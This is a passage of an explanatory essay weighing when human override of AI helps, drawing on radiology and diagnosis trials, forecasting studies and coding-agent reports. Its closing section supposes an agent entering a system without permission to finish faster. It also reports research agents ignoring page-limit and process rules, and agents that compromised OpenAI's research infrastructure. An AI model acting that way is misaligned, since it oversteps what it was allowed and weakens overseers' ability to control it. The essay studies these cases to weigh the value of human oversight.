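The method requires measuring only how often people are right when they see each possible AI probability. If the AI's probabilities are accurate and it rates a statement 95 percent likely to be true, its answer will be right 95 percent of the time. If people who see that figure are right only 90 percent of the time, the system should use the AI's answer without asking them. It should ask them if the AI's probability is 55 percent and people who see it are right 70 percent of the time.

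The researchers used a first round of the experiment to predict how well five designs would do, then tested them in a second. Every prediction was within 1.6 percentage points of the result. The best design accepted the AI's answer when the AI was confident and sent the other statements to people along with the AI's probability. Hiding the probability from people made no detectable difference. As in radiology, nearly all the benefit came from dividing the cases between people and the AI rather than having both work on the same case.

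The participants, though, gave the AI's probability roughly the right weight and trusted their own judgement too much, whereas the radiologists had underweighted the AI. The method also assumes that people's accuracy depends only on the probability they see. Amin and colleagues point out that this is less likely to hold when the person and the AI share evidence. In fact-checking, the correlation between people's assessments and the AI's was only 0.13 to 0.20. It is probably much higher when a radiologist and a program look at the same X-ray, so a hospital could not simply copy the design.

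The August 2026 revision of the fact-checking study also estimates the effect of using a better AI. The experiment used GPT-4o, a leading model in mid-2024. With GPT-5.6 Sol, a frontier model of mid-2026, the best design would still send a substantial but much smaller share of statements to people, and would be only negligibly more accurate than the AI alone. This is a projection, since nobody repeated the experiment with the new model. It may overestimate people's accuracy, because statements that are difficult for a better AI could be harder for people too.

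### Adviser, second reader or sole reader

Hospitals can use image-reading AI in three main ways, which differ in who can overrule whom.

When AI acts as an adviser, the program shows the radiologist its probabilities or marks suspicious areas on the image, and she writes the report. She has the final say on every image. Approved tools usually work in this supporting role, according to Agarwal and colleagues. This arrangement gives the radiologist the most opportunities to correct the AI's mistakes, but also the most opportunities to override its correct answers.

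AI used for triage sorts images before anyone reads them. In the mildest version, it only moves urgent scans to the front of the queue, and radiologists still read everything. In a stronger version, it decides how many people read each image. AI used as a second reader gives its own assessment in addition to a radiologist's. If the two disagree, other radiologists review the image and make the final decision.

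The MASAI trial in Sweden tested a form of triage in breast cancer screening, where two radiologists normally read every mammogram. It randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard double reading or AI-supported screening. In the AI group, the program gave each mammogram a risk score. Most mammograms went to one radiologist, and those with the highest scores went to two. The radiologists could use the AI's marks, but they made every decision to call a woman back.

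| | AI-supported screening | Standard double reading |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found between screenings | 82 | 93 |

AI support led to 29 percent more cancers found at screening, with almost the same number of false alarms and 44 percent fewer readings. Finding more cancers isn't always a benefit, because some would never have caused harm. The cancers that appear between screenings are a better test, since they include those that screening missed. The AI group had 12 percent fewer of these, according to the trial's report in The Lancet in January 2026. This showed that AI-supported screening was not materially worse by this measure, but the difference could have been due to chance.

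MASAI is strong evidence that AI improved the screening programme. But it had no AI-alone arm, so it can't show whether the radiologists improved on the AI.

ScreenTrustCAD, an earlier Swedish study published in 2023, comes closer to answering that question. Two radiologists and an AI each read the mammograms of 55,581 women, and radiologists then discussed every case that any of the three had flagged. From these results, the researchers worked out that two radiologists would have found 250 cancers, the AI alone 246, and one radiologist with the AI 261.

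Adding a radiologist to the AI thus caught 15 more cancers, or about one for every 3,700 mammograms she read. A comparison of averages could easily miss this gain. Whether it is worth her time and the extra false alarms depends on the value of finding a cancer early. Even in the AI-only calculation, radiologists reviewed everything the AI flagged and could overrule its alarms, but they could not overrule its decision to clear a mammogram.

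A hospital that lets AI read some images alone accepts the same limit, because a radiologist can overrule the program only on the images it passes on. The program clears the images it rates most likely to be normal, and nobody else looks at them. The hospital can make the program more cautious or switch it off, but it can't catch a tumour the program missed on an image that nobody opened. Agarwal and colleagues' results for high-confidence all-clears support this arrangement, although they come from old cases in which no patient's treatment was at stake.

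Some specialists now want to divide the work more clearly between radiologists and AI. The cardiologist Eric Topol and Pranav Rajpurkar, who worked on the chest X-ray experiment, argued for this in an editorial in the Radiological Society of North America's journal (RSNA, 2025). Rajpurkar said that radiologists were "stuck between distrust and dependence". The radiologist Nina Kottler told Radiology Today that AI might take the lead in triage and radiologists in complex or rare cases, but that patients don't want AI to care for them autonomously. Her objection is partly about authority, so greater accuracy would not necessarily resolve it.

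### What makes radiology different from chess

The clearest reason human override might last longer in radiology is that a radiologist, unlike a centaur player, may have information the software lacks. A cloudy patch on a lung may be fluid, pus or blood, and pneumonia is more likely if the patient has a persistent cough, cancer if not. A radiologist can learn about the cough from the referring doctor's notes and use it to correct the software.

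In the experiment, however, the patient's history reduced error by only 4 percent, and CheXpert beat most radiologists without it. Radiologists' advantage in having the history may also be temporary. Agarwal and colleagues attribute the software's lack of access largely to privacy rules and the work of removing patients' names from written notes, rather than to anything software couldn't learn.

A radiologist's oversight is also valuable because conditions change. The rules of chess stay the same, but hospitals buy new scanners and treat new groups of patients, and a program may do worse on images unlike those it learned from. A radiologist might notice that its answers have stopped making sense, but only if she sees the images, and under autonomous reading she would not see the ones it wrongly cleared. She also has to stay in practice. Margondai and colleagues discuss a contested study of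 endoscopists that raises the possibility that routine use of AI weakens unaided skill.

Corrections also matter more in medicine than in high-level chess, where a better move often leads to the same draw. A radiologist who spots a treatable cancer that the software missed may save a life, even if she does so once in several thousand scans. But overriding the software when it is right can do just as much harm. Higher stakes therefore make it more important to know the net value of overrides, but don't guarantee that it is positive.

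The fact that some errors are worse than others is a weaker argument for keeping the radiologist than it may seem. In the experiment, radiologists recommended follow-up in 31 percent of decisions, although the experts found the abnormality in only about 15 percent of cases. That caution is reasonable if a miss is worse than a false alarm, but a hospital can make software equally cautious by lowering the score at which it raises an alarm. Counting all errors equally could make a cautious radiologist look worse than she is, but it could also make her look better than software set to be even more cautious.

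In radiology, the effect of override is mostly hidden because the correct diagnosis is uncertain and can take a long time to emerge. A chess player knows the result within hours, and anyone can check the moves with a stronger engine. Many chest conditions have no definitive test, and doctors usually order further tests only when somebody already suspects a problem. If a radiologist wrongly sends a patient home, the hospital may never record the error. Even the five Mount Sinai experts were clearly on one side or the other in only about 70 percent of cases. Radiologists could therefore pass the crossover point without anyone noticing, whereas centaur players saw their advantage disappear in tournament results. The same uncertainty could also hide radiologists' successes, so it is not evidence that they have passed that point.

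Besides reading images, radiologists advise other doctors on which scan to order, explain results and carry out procedures such as biopsies. Agarwal and colleagues note that an AI can replace a radiologist in reading a particular case and still make her more valuable in the job as a whole. A hospital that let software clear half its chest X-rays could still need more radiologists than before, because cheaper reading might lead doctors to order more scans and give radiologists more time for their other work.

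## Doctors and diagnostic language models

The program in the chest X-ray experiment received only the image, so a radiologist who had also read the patient's history had information the program lacked. A large language model can use the history too. Given a written case with symptoms, examination findings and test results, it produces a list of possible diagnoses with reasons for each. A doctor working from the same written case has little information that the model lacks.

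In late 2023, Goh, Gallo and colleagues ran the trial that drew attention to this, published as *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024). They gave 50 American doctors, about half of them still in training, an hour to work through up to six written cases. All the doctors could use ordinary references such as Google and the medical site UpToDate, and half could also use GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. The cases described real patients and had never been public, so they could not have been in GPT-4's training data.

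For each case, the doctors wrote three possible diagnoses, the findings for and against each, a final diagnosis and up to three next steps. Graders marked the answers without knowing which group they came from. The median score was 76 percent with GPT-4 and 74 percent without it. The adjusted difference was 2 points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −4 to 8, so any benefit from GPT-4 was probably small.

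The researchers also gave the cases to GPT-4 themselves, and its median score was 92 percent. After adjustment, it scored 16 points higher than the doctors without GPT-4. Goh and colleagues had not expected this. The doctors who had GPT-4's help scored 76 percent, so they appeared not to have made full use of it.

### Why the 92 percent was weak evidence

The model's score is based on 18 answers, from three runs through six cases. The confidence interval for its 16-point lead is 2 to 30 points, so the lead could be trivial or very large.

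The doctors also never saw the answers that scored 92 percent. The researchers had refined their instructions to GPT-4 over several attempts, while the doctors typed their own questions with no training in how to ask them. A doctor who asks GPT-4 about one symptom and gets a reply about only that symptom has not rejected any advice. The gap between 76 and 92 percent therefore includes good advice that doctors either rejected or never received, and the trial can't separate the two.

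The marking scheme may have favoured the model as well. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) reused the scheme in *From Tool to Teammate* and reported that it had 19 points, only four of them for the final diagnosis and next steps. The other 15 were for plausible alternatives and the evidence for and against them. A language model can fill in that part of the form in seconds, but a doctor with ten minutes per case may leave some of it blank even when she has the right diagnosis.

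Goh and colleagues warned against using their result to justify diagnosis without a doctor. Clinicians had selected and summarized the information in each case, which is a large part of diagnosis.

### Showing doctors the model's full answer

Everett and colleagues ran their trial a year later with 70 other doctors and the same six cases. They set up a version of GPT-4 to write its own assessment, compare it with the doctor's and comment on where the two disagreed. A member of the team showed the doctors how to paste in the whole case, so this time they got a full answer. One group saw the AI's assessment before giving their own, and the other gave theirs first.

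Doctors averaged 75 percent with ordinary references, 82 percent when the AI gave a second opinion and 85 percent when it gave its opinion first. Everett and colleagues report the AI's own score as 87 percent in their results and 90 percent in their summary. They based it on 30 of the replies that doctors in the AI-first group had received, which makes it a much better baseline than the one in the 2023 trial. Doctors with the AI clearly did better than doctors without it in this trial, but neither AI-assisted group's score differed significantly from the AI's own, so there was no sign that doctors improved on the AI.

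It is unclear why these doctors gained so much more than those in 2023. The new setup may have helped, but the doctors also had more experience with AI, and no group used ordinary GPT-4 for comparison.

When the doctor went first, the AI evidently let the doctor's opinion influence its analysis, although Everett and colleagues had told it to analyze each case before considering that opinion. In a sample of 29 cases from each group, the AI's list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48 percent of the time when it had seen them. When it hadn't, its list included all three of another doctor's diagnoses for the same case only 3 percent of the time. If the AI repeats the doctor's diagnoses, the double counting described earlier becomes more likely.

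Doctors who answered before seeing the AI's opinion could then revise their answers, and their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. These figures measure how the AI's opinion affected the doctors' answers, not whether the doctors made the AI's answers better or worse.

In the dermatology study *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, August 2026), 46 doctors answered 16 multiple-choice questions each. They first answered alone, then saw the answer of a language model that could search guidelines, textbooks and case reports, and then gave a final answer. The published counts are enough to work out all the combinations of the doctors' and the model's answers.

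| Doctor's first answer | AI's answer | Decisions | Final answer right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right | Right | 473 | 467 |
| Right | Wrong | 48 | 31 |
| Wrong | Right | 171 | 110 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 44 | 0 |
| All | | 736 | 608 |

The doctors' accuracy rose from 71 to 83 percent, but the AI alone was right 87.5 percent of the time. When doctors overrode the AI, they corrected 31 wrong answers and changed 67 right answers to wrong ones, a net loss of about five correct answers per hundred. Chance would very rarely produce a difference that large if each decision were independent, but answers from the same doctor or to the same question are not fully independent.

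Most of the loss came from doctors who did not accept a correct answer when they saw it. In 61 of the 67 spoiling overrides, the doctor's answer was wrong both before and after seeing the right one. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) offers an untested hypothesis about why good advice can be hard to use. A radiologist can check a mark on an image by looking at that spot, but checking a diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as reaching one.

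The doctors' first answers were right in 48 of the 92 cases where the AI erred. Someone who always knew which of the two to believe would have scored 94 percent, well above either alone. But the doctors gave up 17 of those 48 correct answers. Citations made this worse. Doctors kept their correct answer in only 8 of the 23 cases where they thought a cited source supported the AI's wrong answer, compared with 23 of the 25 where they saw no such support. Perceived support also made doctors far more willing to accept correct advice, so hiding the citations would have a drawback too.

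These doctors corrected about a third of the AI's errors and spoiled a tenth of its correct answers. At those rates, their crossover point is an AI error rate of about 24 percent, above which their changes improve accuracy and below which they reduce it. The AI in the study used Llama-4 Scout, a fairly weak open model, and erred 12.5 percent of the time. With GPT-5 instead, the same system answered 93 percent of a larger set of these questions correctly. If doctors corrected and spoiled its answers at the same rates, the net loss would be about seven correct answers per hundred.

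That loss may be specific to exam-style questions, some of which could have been in the models' training data. Chanda and colleagues also tested the system on open-ended questions from newly published case reports, where the GPT-5 version scored 80.5 percent and the Llama 4 version scored 62 percent. An AI that is wrong 38 percent of the time leaves a doctor much more to correct. No doctors took part in that test, so their own accuracy on such cases is unknown.

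### Doctors given wrong advice

In the summer of 2025, Qazi, Ali and colleagues ran a trial in Pakistan to see whether doctors would catch errors planted in an AI's advice (*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*). All 44 doctors had completed 20 hours of training in how to use language models and evaluate their output. Half received GPT-4o's real recommendations on six written cases. The other half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases, and could ignore any of the recommendations.

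Doctors scored an average of 85 percent with the real advice and 73 percent with the altered advice. Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5 percent of cases in the first group and 76 percent in the second. Qazi and colleagues conclude that training didn't protect doctors from automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. Sánchez points out that every participant had received the training, so the trial can't show whether it reduced the bias.

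The same figures also support human override. If the planted errors made the AI's leading diagnosis wrong in all three cases, the altered advice would have been right at most half the time. The doctors who received it were right 76 percent of the time, so their judgement added at least 26 percentage points. They corrected many of the bad recommendations but missed others. However, hardly any hospital would use an AI that was wrong in half its cases, and almost any competent reviewer would improve on an AI with that error rate.

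Experiments with medical images show that an AI can impair a doctor's ability to correct its mistakes. Sánchez describes one by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions supposedly from an AI. The least experienced gave the correct rating 80 percent of the time when the suggestion was right and 20 percent when it was wrong. Even the most experienced fell from 82 to 46 percent. In a study of ten readers, the median detection rate for cancers the AI failed to flag was 71 percent without the AI and 39 percent with it. Both experiments included far more AI errors than a working system would make, so they show that doctors can be misled but not how often this happens in practice.

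Estimates based on doctors working alone overstate how often doctors would correct an AI's errors. A radiologist who, reading scans without an AI's help, finds 71 percent of the cancers it misses may not find them after seeing that it reported no cancer.

Warning the doctor is one possible remedy. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 trained doctors worked on six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors planted in three. Half also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic-light signal for each case, based on ratings of the advice by three models from different developers. They scored 7.6 points higher than the other half (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

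The warnings came from other models, so a program might be able to reject the flagged advice without asking a doctor. The trial did not compare automatic rejection with a doctor's judgment. It also used errors that people had invented, which other models may catch more easily than mistakes that models tend to share.

### Combining opinions without a final say

A doctor can also contribute to a diagnosis without overriding anything. Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, used 2,133 written cases from the Human Diagnosis Project, an online platform where doctors practise on each other's cases. They had 40,762 responses from doctors, each with one or more possible diagnoses, and asked five language models from 2023 and early 2024 for their five most likely diagnoses in order. A program matched different names for the same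 disease and then scored each diagnosis $d$:

$$S(d) = \sum_i \frac{w_i}{r_i(d)}$$

Here $r_i(d)$ is the position of the diagnosis in contributor $i$'s list, and $w_i$ is a weight based on past accuracy. All doctors had the same weight, and each model had its own. A diagnosis gets nothing from contributors that didn't list it.

Suppose a model with weight 1 ranks pneumonia first and a lung clot second, and a doctor with weight 0.8 ranks the clot first and heart failure second. Pneumonia scores 1, heart failure scores 0.4, and the clot scores 0.5 + 0.8 = 1.3. The clot wins even though the model, which is more accurate, ranked pneumonia first, and the doctor never had to decide whether to trust the model.

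Four of the five models were more accurate than the average doctor. Even so, combining any of the models with one doctor's list gave better results than either alone. Groups of several doctors and several models did best.

Zöller and colleagues attribute this to people and models making different errors. Depending on the model, the right diagnosis was missing from its list in 34 to 54 percent of cases. In 30 to 38 percent of those, an individual doctor had named it, usually in first place. Even at the low end of both ranges, a doctor supplied a diagnosis that the model had missed in about one case in ten. Wrong answers were scattered over thousands of diseases, so a doctor and a model were much more likely to agree on the right diagnosis than on a wrong one.

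Doctors in ordinary trials have the same knowledge but must recognise for themselves when the model is wrong. The scoring rule avoids some of the losses in the dermatology study because nobody can keep a wrong answer after seeing a right one, or abandon a right one because a citation looks convincing. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) likewise argues for combining independent judgements instead of showing people an AI's recommendation.

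It is unclear whether the gain will survive stronger models. Adding a doctor helped the best model least and the worst model most, as one would expect if a doctor's contribution shrinks as the AI improves. All five models are now more than two years old. The cases were also chosen partly for teaching, and Zöller and colleagues think the improvements are probably an upper limit on what clinics could expect. On the other hand, the GPT-5 version of the system in the dermatology study got one in five new case reports wrong, so there are still errors for someone to correct.

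A model can also be paired with other models instead of a doctor. *Combining Insights From Multiple Large Language Models Improves Diagnostic Accuracy* (2024) pooled several models' diagnoses on 200 cases from the same platform. Zöller and colleagues found that five models together were more likely than any single one to include the right diagnosis in their top five, but only about as good as the best one at ranking it first. Adding doctors improved on the five models. The models were too alike to replace a doctor, particularly in their errors, because two models were more likely to make the same mistake than a doctor and a model were.

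This is evidence that a varied group of machines can't do everything a human partner does, despite what the chess experiments with mixed engines might suggest. But it applies only to five general-purpose models trained in broadly similar ways, whereas Zahavy and colleagues trained their versions of AlphaZero to differ.

### The separate tasks in a diagnosis

Almost everything above concerns naming a disease from a finished description, which newer systems do very well. Margondai and colleagues discuss a Microsoft-affiliated study in which an AI system diagnosed 80 to 85.5 percent of 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, while 21 doctors averaged 20 percent. They consider the comparison weak because the journal picks extreme cases and the doctors were generalists who could not search the web or consult colleagues. Experienced doctors may need the most help with rare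 diseases, the cases where one might expect them to be most needed. In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), AI assistance helped specialists most with diseases affecting fewer than one person in 100,000.

*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) reports a test of an AI assistant for doctors to use while questioning patients. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations in which another AI played the patient. In some consultations, the assistant listened and suggested diagnoses and further questions. The doctor's top three diagnoses included the right one 75 percent of the time with the assistant and 62 percent without it. Consultations took about 11 percent longer with the assistant. One author works for the company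 that makes it.

The assistant had only the information the doctor chose to ask about, so scoring its suggestions would not show how well it could interview a patient by itself. The study also provides no evidence on whether a doctor should be able to overrule it. When the assistant's suggestion was wrong, doctors who could see it gave the same wrong diagnosis in 56 percent of cases, compared with 39 percent for doctors who couldn't, though that difference could be due to chance.

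In a randomized trial in working clinics, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a chatbot interviewed patients before they saw a specialist. The researchers found no detectable difference between doctors' notes for patients who had used the chatbot and those who hadn't, whether on history, examination, diagnosis, tests or treatment. This is some evidence that the doctors weren't simply copying the chatbot's conclusions, but it doesn't show whether their decisions were better than the chatbot's would have been.

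Physical examination is even less of a test of override, because a doctor who feels a lump and records it may help the AI a great deal without overruling its diagnosis. None of these studies compares a doctor's examination with a machine's. The written cases report the findings as facts, and the simulated patients in Spain supplied them on request.

*Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026) compared doctors with five AI systems on about 150 primary care cases. Doctors scored 67 out of 100 for choosing tests and 61 for initial treatment. The best model, Anthropic's Opus, scored 90 and 87, and all five systems scored higher than the doctors on both. Graders rated 21 percent of the doctors' answers poor or very poor, compared with 5 percent of Opus's. The doctors and AI systems worked separately, so the scores give a baseline for a doctor to beat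 but don't measure what she would do with the AI's plan in front of her.

A trial has also tested doctors and a language model working together on treatment decisions. *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning* randomly assigned 92 doctors to manage five written cases with or without GPT-4. According to *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, those with GPT-4 scored 6.5 points higher and took about two minutes longer per case. *AI Consilium* (2026) adds that they did not automatically outperform GPT-4 alone, so the trial is evidence of augmentation but not of complementarity.

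Doctors' overrides of a language model measurably reduced accuracy in one setting, the dermatology questions, where the AI was usually right and the doctors lost about five correct answers per hundred by overriding it. The wrong-advice trial implies that overrides have a large benefit, but only because the researchers had corrupted half the AI's recommendations. With older models, adding a doctor's independent opinion measurably improved results, though the doctor didn't have the final say. None of these trials compared doctors' final decisions on real patients with what a language model would have decided alone. Whether overrides help or hurt in that setting depends on the model's error rate there, which is still unknown.

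## Whether general-purpose AI repeats the chess pattern

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said on a podcast in February 2026 that software engineering was in a "centaur phase", in which engineers and AI together do better than either alone, but that this phase might be "very brief". According to Slashdot's *Anthropic's CEO Says AI and Software Engineers Are in 'Centaur Phase'*, he argued that 15 to 20 years earlier a person checking a chess engine's moves could beat any engine or person playing alone, but that machines had since completely overtaken such teams. He expected the same to happen in software, and entry-level office work to be disrupted within a few years.

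The chess record supports the direction of this forecast better than its speed. Centaurs still scored slightly above engines in 2014, nine years after ZackS won. The word "entirely" is also too strong, because the last tournaments did not show that a skilled person made an engine worse.

Software could still move faster than chess did. Margondai and colleagues find that where AI has overtaken experts on a well-defined test, it has often gone from well below their level to matching or beating them in only a year or two. In late 2023, for example, PhD-level experts scored 65 percent on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, while the best model scored 39 percent. About a year later, models had passed the experts. But an AI can beat an expert working alone long before it reaches the crossover point. Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997, and people could still improve on engines for well over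 a decade afterwards.

Other writers expect people to remain useful by doing different work, such as choosing goals, framing problems and checking results. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* says that human scientists' remaining strengths include identifying questions that matter, rather than ones that are merely solvable. Margondai and colleagues favour a similar shift but acknowledge that it has so far barely appeared in labour-market data.

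This view is compatible with Amodei's. An engineer might no longer add value by checking code but still add value by deciding what to build. How long she continues to do so depends on whether AI learns to make those decisions too.

### Software and AI research

*Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) gives figures on OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. The company says it now has an automated "research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to release a model.

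Agents succeeded more often in July 2026 than in January, but they still needed a lot of steering. Over six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. OpenAI reported these results itself. It used an AI classifier to judge which tasks had succeeded and left out those with an uncertain outcome.

An intervention may not be a correcting override. Suppose people stepped in on 60 of every 100 successful tasks. The agent alone would have completed 40 if they did so only when it was stuck, but it might have completed all 100 if they did so out of habit. The human contribution could therefore be anything from zero to 60 successes. The figure also leaves out tasks that failed because a person interfered, so it doesn't give either $p_c$ or $p_s$.

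Amodei's claim about software has the same problem. OpenAI's figures have no comparison group of code accepted unchanged from the agent, so we can't tell from them whether OpenAI's engineers are in a centaur phase.

Close review appears to be getting harder. By mid-August, the research organization was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. Even a researcher who only supervised would have had about 20 minutes to review each hour of agent work.

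Supervision also takes people's time, which is easy to overlook. Margondai and colleagues criticize the popular claim that models do professional tasks a hundred times faster and more cheaply than people. That figure includes only the cost of running the model, not the time people spend specifying the task, checking the output and fitting it into other work. Much of that time belongs in $k$, the cost of keeping a person able to override.

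Agents do much worse when the task is poorly defined. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions of two papers and gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model. The papers were unpublished, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. Each agent had six days, \$3,000 to spend on the model and additional computing credits. One of each paper's original authors then reviewed the agent's version as if for a leading conference.

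The reviewers rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments and repairs to failing machines. They had also started with ideas much like the original authors', but dropped the most ambitious ones after small, weak tests. One agent planned about 42 hours of exploration and settled on a method after five. Neither agent used half its model budget.

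The results do not support the idea that checking is a safe job for people. The agents sent their drafts to AI reviewers, and the reviewer built into the system never recommended acceptance. The AI reviews raised many of the objections that human reviewers later made, though they mixed serious problems with trivial ones. The agents lacked the judgement to act on this criticism properly, adding caveats and narrowing their claims when they needed to start again. However, both papers were bad, so an AI reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as perceptive.

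A good supervisor would very probably have helped these agents, but the experiment had no arm in which a researcher steered the work. It also covered only two papers, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them and had their own preferred answers to the questions. A repeat of one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol produced similar failures, so the result doesn't depend on a single model. Kirgis and colleagues plan further runs with newer models.

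Expert predictions were unreliable. Twelve of the study's coauthors made predictions before seeing any results. Most correctly expected the agents to take shortcuts, but nine of the 11 who answered a question about engineering wrongly expected the agents to get trapped in errors they couldn't fix. People who decide where to keep human supervision by guessing what AI can't do may put it in the wrong place.

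### Forecasting

Forecasting is a better test than research because everyone can answer the same question and the correct answer eventually becomes known. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde, 2026) used 30 American technology projects raising money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter. The projects launched after the models' training data ended, and everyone made their predictions while fundraising was still under way. Language models and 346 managers compared projects two at a time and predicted which would raise more. Three investors with MBAs ranked all 30.

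The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, put about 79 percent of pairs in the right order, compared with roughly 60 percent for the best human forecaster. Its ranking had a correlation of 0.74 with the actual outcome, where 1 means a perfect match and 0 means no relationship. The human correlations ranged from 0.04 to 0.45. Combining human predictions with the models' was no more accurate than using the best model alone.

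That comparison is a little unfair to the combinations. With 30 projects, a correlation of 0.74 has a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 0.5 to 0.87, and several other models scored above 0.60, so some of the winner's lead was probably luck. A firm could not have known in advance which model would win, and a hybrid that lost narrowly to the best model might still have beaten the one the firm would have picked.

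These hybrids combined separate predictions, so nobody overrode anything. Zöller and colleagues did something similar in diagnosis, and adding one doctor's independent opinion improved every model. The results may differ because the doctors knew a good deal and many of the managers did not. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, describes evidence that a weaker forecaster can add more than a stronger one if the weaker one's errors are unrelated to everyone else's. But a forecaster whose predictions are nearly random adds nothing, even if they are independent.

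The survey also describes a preregistered study in which AI assistance made people's forecasts more accurate, even when the researchers instructed the assistant to be overconfident. This result is evidence of augmentation but not of complementarity.

The three fields don't show a common stage of development. People were well behind the best model at ranking Kickstarter projects, where the task was narrow and both sides had the same information. In open-ended research, the agents working alone were still far from good enough. The results for software are unclear. If there is a centaur phase, it starts and ends at different times for different tasks within the same job.

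### What generality changes

Chess engines could only play chess, so when centaur players lost their influence over the moves, they could still choose the engines, hardware and opening libraries. A general-purpose system can also take over the work people move to next.

OpenAI's figures show this happening on a small scale. In January 2026, its researchers used agents mainly to write code for research and infrastructure. By August, they were also using agents much more for technical help and for monitoring training runs. Several teams that held office hours to help colleagues with failing experiments saw attendance fall, and one stopped holding them. People might have expected to keep this checking and configuring work after agents learned to write the code.

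High-level planning still makes up a minimal share of what the agents write. This is weaker evidence of human control than it may seem, because OpenAI measured the share by volume of text. A recommendation to abandon a project takes one sentence, while the code for the project may take thousands of lines.

AI probably won't take over all the remaining jobs at the same rate. Developers can train a model by trial and error on any task where a program can score the result, so those tasks tend to be automated first. A program can't score the choice of a research question in the same way. That may protect the person who makes the choice, but it also makes it hard to tell whether she is adding anything. As automation continues, people could end up mostly in work where nobody can measure the value of their overrides.

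OpenAI makes the related point that as agents do more, the tasks that are hardest to automate take up a larger share of researchers' time and limit the pace of everything else. A person's decisions on those tasks could become more valuable even as her contribution to the others shrinks to nothing.

Broader competence also removes some failures in unfamiliar cases, since fewer cases are unfamiliar to a system that has learned from more. Margondai and colleagues list novel problems among the areas where people still have an advantage, but the scores they cite date from 2023 to 2025, and they note that the advantage has been shrinking benchmark by benchmark.

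But a general system can fail at things a narrow one never gets wrong. A chess engine has the rules built in, whereas Ciancarini and Pareschi point out that a language model has to keep track of the board and the rules as it plays. Some researchers test whether its moves are legal. The research agents knew a great deal about machine learning but gave up too early on questions nobody had answered before. People also use a more general system in more kinds of situations, so it can keep encountering unfamiliar ones even as it learns to handle each kind better.

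People would be especially useful in those cases if they knew the limits of their own competence better than AI does. Margondai and colleagues think human experts do, citing studies in which models stated high confidence whether or not they were right. Newer results are less favourable to people. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) measured how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Stated confidence scored 0.73 for Anthropic's Sonnet and 0.68 for Google's Gemini, while agreement within groups of three human raters scored 0.64. These results don't refute the claim about experts, because the raters were online workers and agreement among three people is a crude measure of confidence.

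### When the agent has the wrong objective

The discussion so far treats an override as a question of who can do the task better. That is right for chess, because the engine and the player have the same objective and the rules define it, so an engine that plays better gives the player more of what she wants. Csaszar and colleagues contrast chess with business strategy, where people have to act on ambiguous information and can't check their judgement until much later.

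A general-purpose agent gets its objective from instructions, which it can misread. It can also understand them but exceed its authority, for example by entering a system without permission because that is the quickest way to finish. An agent can therefore do the wrong thing even if it is better at the work than any person. A person's override can have value in these cases even though she is the weaker partner, because she knows what she meant and what she has allowed. In the terms of Amin and colleagues' model, her intentions are evidence the AI can obtain only to the extent that she has expressed them.

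In a mild example, the research agents exceeded a strict nine-page limit even though they could count pages, which would have disqualified both papers. They also ignored rules about how long to explore and how often to seek reviews. But not every failure to follow instructions needs a person to catch it, since a short program could have rejected a ten-page paper.

The value of override still depends on how often the person interferes when nothing is wrong. Suppose the invented reviewer, who corrects 40 percent of errors and spoils 3 percent of correct decisions, oversees an agent that carries out every task perfectly but misunderstands what people want in one case in 200. Per 100 cases, she prevents 0.2 misunderstandings and spoils about three good decisions. She does more good than harm only if a misunderstanding is more than about 15 times as harmful as a spoiled decision. If she steps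 in only when she is sure, correcting 15 percent of errors and spoiling 0.2 percent of correct decisions, that threshold falls to about 2.7 times.

Greater capability could change the result of this calculation in either direction. Understanding instructions is partly a skill, so better models may misread fewer of them. But an agent that can do more before anyone notices can also do more damage, which raises $L_c$. Authority is a separate matter, because a person who refuses permission is deciding what the agent may do, and she doesn't have to predict the outcome better than the agent does.

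In July 2026, OpenAI discovered that its agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It temporarily shut down the service it used for training and restored it with tighter restrictions. It also paused reinforcement learning, a form of training, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. To make these decisions, people had to find out what the agents were doing and have the power to stop it, but they didn't have to be better than the agents at the agents' tasks.

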